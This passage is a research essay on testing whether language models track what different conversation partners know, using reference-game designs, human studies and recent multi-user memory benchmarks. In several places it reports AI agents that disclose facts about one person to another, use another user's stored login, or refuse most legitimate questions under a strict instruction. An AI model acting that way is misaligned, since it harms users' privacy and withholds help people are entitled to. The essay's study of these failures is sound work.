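| Adjusts to Tom | 6 words, 95% right | 14 words, 90% right | 8 words | 5 points |
| Stays brief | 6 words, 95% right | 6 words, 55% right | 0 words | 40 points |

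If researchers scored only accuracy, the director that stays brief would show a much larger partner-specific gain. That gain is real, but it comes from Mia, who has learned the director's names while Tom hasn't. A director shows evidence of a partner model when it uses more words with Tom and he still finds the figures. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes the same drawback of brevity in people's messages. In an experiment by Fussell and Krauss, people described abstract shapes either for themselves or for someone else. The descriptions they wrote for themselves were shorter, and strangers understood them less accurately.

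The first description Tom receives is the most informative, because once he has asked a question or picked the wrong card, even a director with no partner model may add words. *Do You Know What I Know?*, a study of how children describe tangrams, therefore counted the words directors used before the matcher gave any feedback.

One change of partner may also be too few. In *Speakers' experiences and audience design* (2002), human directors adjusted more at the second change of partner than at the first, apparently because they had learned what kind of description the situation required. A language model might likewise need to see one newcomer fail before it adjusts. Bringing Mia back afterwards is also a useful check. A director that tracks its partners should return to the short names at once, but one that has only become more cautious will not.

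### Changing the history, the words and the matcher

With a language model, researchers can also keep Mia as the partner and change the record of the game. Erasing the record wouldn't distinguish between practice, copying and a partner model, because a director relying on any of these would go back to long descriptions.

A more informative test is to replace the record with another pair's, leaving the other matcher's name in it. A director that had only practised could use the other pair's experience just as well as its own. A copying director would give Mia names for the figures that she had never heard. A director with a partner model would describe the figures in full, because Mia took no part in those rounds.

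This is stronger evidence than a comparison with pseudo-pairs, which Wang and colleagues call a diagnostic check rather than a causal test. Researchers can go further by changing only the matcher's name in the record, from Mia to Tom. If the director then uses the short names with Tom and long descriptions with Mia, its choice depends on which matcher the record names.

*Invented labels* such as "the morvit" are useful because nobody can guess which figure they refer to, so using one with someone who hasn't learned it is clearly a mistake. A director that uses "the ice skater" with Tom may have made a sensible guess, since he might understand that name without ever having heard it. If the software makes up a new word for every game, the director also can't have learned it in training. Nonsense words from psychology experiments would be a poor choice because they appear in published papers.

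A *change in the partner's ability* tests whether the director keeps its information up to date. Suppose the figures are coloured, and after round 3 Mia's screen switches to black and white. The director isn't told, but Mia starts to make mistakes whenever a description depends on colour. A copying director would drop its colour words one by one as they failed, while one that had worked out that Mia could no longer see colour would stop using it altogether. Mon-Williams and colleagues made a similar change by swapping an Overcooked agent's partner for one with the opposite strengths.

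Penalising a director for each word it uses gives a director that knows what the matcher understands a reason to use that knowledge. The penalty would make almost any director briefer, so the test is whether the director shortens its descriptions sooner for a matcher who learns names quickly than for one who learns them slowly.

*A matcher from another model family* shows whether two AI systems succeed together only because they have the same training. If a GPT director's short names also work with a Claude matcher after some feedback, identical weights can't be the reason. A human matcher would provide a stronger test, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

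### Two listeners who know different things

The most demanding behavioural test puts two partners with different knowledge into one conversation. The director has the same conversation history whichever partner it addresses, so neither the length of that history nor how recently a word was used can explain any difference in how it treats them.

Mia and Tom join the same chat with an AI director. While Tom is away, Mia learns that one figure is called "the morvit". While Mia is away, Tom learns that another is called "the talp". Both then return, and the director has to describe each figure to one of them, addressing that person by name. Each word carries a small penalty, so a full description is wasteful for someone who knows the label.

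| Director | Morvit, to Mia | Morvit, to Tom | Talp, to Mia | Talp, to Tom | Suitable choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the label | Suitable | Unclear | Unclear | Suitable | 2 of 4 |
| Always describes in full | Too long | Suitable | Suitable | Too long | 2 of 4 |
| Label for Mia, full description for Tom | Suitable | Suitable | Unclear | Too long | 2 of 4 |
| Tracks who learned what | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable | 4 of 4 |

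The second label makes it possible to detect the director in the third row. If Mia were the only one who had learned a label, a director could pass by treating Tom as a beginner in everything. With two labels, each simple policy makes a suitable choice exactly half the time.

In Yoon and Brown-Schmidt's *Aim Low* experiments, human directors switched between partners and gave longer descriptions to the one with whom they had less common ground. When they spoke to both at once, they chose descriptions that suited the less informed person. In *Audience Design in Multiparty Conversation*, the same researchers found that speakers could keep track of what each of up to four partners knew. With groups of three or four, speakers tried to balance the listeners' needs rather than cater only to the least informed person. So the test could include a third kind of turn, addressed to Mia and Tom together,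 where the director should describe the morvit in full.

A director could still score four out of four by searching the conversation for the listener's name and reusing whatever label appears nearby. This shortcut would already be a small partner model, because it links labels to people, but it would be a poor guide to what those people know.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992, *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*) varied how a new partner had experienced the earlier rounds, which suggests a way to tell partner modelling from learned style. Directors kept using their short names for the figures with someone who had silently taken part in the first conversation. They treated someone who had only heard it much like a complete stranger. Their references became less efficient even when the new partner had heard everything and seen the figures but hadn't been a participant.

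In the AI version, Tom could watch the morvit rounds without typing anything. He would know the label, though his name would hardly appear near it. In another condition, he could read and reply to the messages but not see the figures. His name would then appear close to the label, but he wouldn't know which figure it meant. A director that judged what Tom knew by whether his name appeared near the label would get both cases wrong. Someone who saw and heard everything without taking part is a less useful case for scoring, because the extra caution people show with such a partner may be unnecessary.

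In a harder version, Tom has learned "the morvit" too, but for a different figure. A director that records only which labels Tom has heard will use the word, and Tom will confidently pick the wrong card. To avoid this, the director has to represent what Tom thinks the word means.

Researchers should also run all these conditions with human directors, because people don't always use what they know about a listener. In an experiment in *Stick or Switch*, participants first described abstract shapes in their own way, then described them to someone whose own description they could see. They had no time pressure and nothing to remember. When the two people saw a shape differently, participants switched to the other person's description in only 43% of trials. In 38%, they kept their own description or just added to it.

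### What language models do with two people in the room

Some systems learned to suit different listeners before chatbots became common, but their designers built this in. In *Know your audience* (2022), a speaker model described a picture to two listener models, and its reward was

reward = listener 1's accuracy − listener 2's accuracy, with each scored 0 or 1

The speaker therefore did best with descriptions that only one of the listeners understood. Because the listeners' weights stayed fixed while the speaker trained, it could learn a style that suited listener 1 without working anything out during a game. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) gave its speaker a separate module that predicted how a less knowledgeable listener would interpret a planned description, and trained one such module for each type of listener. Each module is an explicit model of an audience, though it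 models a type of listener rather than an individual.

Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, come closer to the two-listener test with general-purpose language models. They wrote 40 conversations in which two people share a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person has a profile of eight facts, only four of which come up in the conversation. In 120 of the turns, one person asks the agent about the other, for example what Robin likes to do in her free time.

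The main results come from two open models with reasoning turned off, Qwen 3.6 (27 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion). An answer counts as "right person" if it used a fact about the person the question was about, and as "wrong person" if it used only facts about the person asking.

| Model and profiles it could see | Right person | Wrong person | Revealed an unspoken fact |
|---|---|---|---|
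| Qwen, only the asker's | 14.5% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, both | 56.2% | 6.5% | 45.3% |
| Mistral, only the asker's | 14.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral, both | 39.1% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

When the models had both profiles, they rarely confused the two people. Qwen never attributed one person's facts to the other, and Mistral did so in only four replies. But both models often told one person details about the other that had never come up. When Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time, Qwen answered that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which Astrid had mentioned.

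The models could tell whom a fact was about, but by default their answers took little account of who had already heard it, which is the information the label test depends on. This failure isn't conclusive, because the original prompt gave the models no reason to hold anything back. When the researchers told Qwen to use only what people had said aloud, the share of relevant answers that revealed unspoken facts fell from 48% to 24%. The share of questions it answered about facts that had come up fell from 75% to 62%, a drop that could be due to chance. So Qwen could partly separate what people had said from what was only in their profiles. A stricter instruction cut disclosures to 9%, but mostly by making Qwen refuse to answer. It answered only 21% of the questions about facts already mentioned.

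The agent can also misidentify who is being addressed. When the wording was ambiguous and the speaker faced someone other than the intended listener, Qwen and Mistral relied on where the speaker was facing at least 85% of the time. Nemotron 3 answered 62% of remarks that were clearly meant for the other person. A director that can't identify its listener will fail the label test even if it tracks exactly what each person has learned, so the software should state the listener's name before every turn.

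### Assistants that remember several people

The same test can run over days instead of minutes if an assistant keeps notes on its users. Several recent benchmarks check whether such assistants apply facts about one user to another, although most test the memory software at least as much as the language model.

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, studied a voice assistant shared by several people in a home. A grandmother who asks about her medication might get an answer shaped by her grandson's questions about games. When the system recognized each voice and loaded only that person's history, the share of replies it attributed to the right person rose from 36% to 61%. Because the software had already removed everyone else's history, the improvement is little evidence of whether a language model can keep people's histories separate by itself. The models the system could run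 on have also all since been replaced by newer ones.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses long, generated workplace chats shared by several people and asks questions whose answers depend on who is asking. For example, a "token" is a piece of text to someone who works on language software, but a login credential to a system designer. GPT-5 answered the questions using notes that various memory systems had made with the older GPT-4o-mini. The best system got 46% right overall, and the best result on ambiguous terms was 38%. GPT-5 usually failed the questions on ambiguous terms even when its notes included the right message.

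These scores understate how well the assistants would do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that a basic retrieval system had failed to answer. They still show that a model can have the relevant message in its input yet interpret a word differently from the person asking.

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer agents remember how each person wants things done. Five simulated users worked with seven agents based on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In the first round only, each user stated preferences for the documents the agents wrote, such as a date format or a ban on em dashes. Without memory, the agents followed 11% of these preferences in later documents. With one pool of notes for everyone, they followed 11% to 15%. This rose to 90% when the system sorted its notes by who should be able to read them.

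On new tasks, the researchers also tested agents with no notes, with the user's own notes, or with a different user's notes. This is the history swap from the table of predictions. A learned style should stay the same whichever notes the agent gets, but behaviour that depends on a particular user's notes should change with them. But the users had stated their preferences outright, so the agents didn't have to infer them from mistakes or hesitations, as a director would.

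The best evidence that models use a name to decide who a note applies to comes from an experiment on passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, simulated tasks such as shopping or sending email. For one app, the agent's notes contained another person's login instead of the user's. When the notes presented this login as part of the user's records, the models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

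The researchers then compared two versions of a more neutral note that differed only in whether they named the owner of each login. Agents used the wrong person's account in 92 of 305 runs without names, but only once with them. Three of the seven models hardly ever misused the note even without names, so the effect comes from the other four. When the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned.

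The name-changing version of the reference game would test for that last result. The login stayed the same, and the agent's behaviour depended on whose name appeared beside it. Models can therefore connect information with a person when the text makes the connection explicit. The two-listener game requires more, because nobody writes "Tom doesn't know this name" into the record, so the director has to work that out from who was there and what they could see.

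### Changing what the model represents

Behaviour alone can't show which information inside the model produced a choice. Researchers would also need to find where the director represents that Tom hasn't learned "the morvit", change that representation and see whether the director's behaviour changes to match. As earlier experiments showed, being able to read such a fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it.

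The two-listener game makes it possible to predict the effects in advance. Suppose the researchers edit the director's internal activity so that it represents Tom as knowing the label. If they have found the right information:

- the director should call the figure "the morvit" when it speaks to Tom;
- Tom should make more mistakes, because he still doesn't know the label;
- descriptions for Mia should stay the same, as should Tom's descriptions of other figures;
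- a random edit of the same size should have no such effect.

The opposite edit, which represents Mia as not knowing the label, should make the director give her a full description she doesn't need. Together, the two edits rule out the possibility that the researchers merely found a general setting for brevity. A change that made every description shorter would pass the first check but fail the third.

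A convincing case for a partner model would combine these results with the behavioural ones. It would show that the director's words depend on who is listening, that this helps the listener, and that editing what the director represents about one listener changes its behaviour towards that listener alone. With closed models, outside researchers can't make such edits and can only change the names and events in the record and observe the effects.

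Hu and colleagues warn that looking inside a model doesn't remove the need to define theory of mind, because researchers have to decide which internal patterns count as beliefs before they can look for them. They suggest taking candidates from existing theories of how people reason. For the reference game, Hawkins and colleagues' theory would predict that the model stores information about Tom's vocabulary separately from information about people's vocabulary in general. Editing the general information should then affect the first description for every new partner, while editing the information about Tom should affect only the descriptions given to him.

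### What a full pass would leave open

Even a director that passed all these tests might not understand that Tom lacks knowledge. Povinelli and Vonk's objection to the chimpanzee experiments applies here. The director could represent that Tom was away when the label came up and follow a rule that people who were away need full descriptions. It would then make the same choices as a director that represented his ignorance. The internal edit doesn't distinguish the two, because the pattern that researchers call "Tom knows the label" might equally represent "Tom was there".

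Researchers could test cases where Tom's presence doesn't match what he knows. He might be present while his screen is frozen, or absent but later read the transcript with the pictures. A director that handled these cases without practice couldn't be using the simple rule about presence, but it could be using a longer one that covers frozen screens and transcripts. As Whiten's argument about internal variables suggests, each new case adds to the list of rules and makes a single idea of what Tom knows a simpler explanation by comparison. However, no number of cases can rule out the list.

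The objection matters more for the claim that a model has full theory of mind than for the narrower claim that it has a partner model, which requires only information such as "Tom was away when we named this figure."
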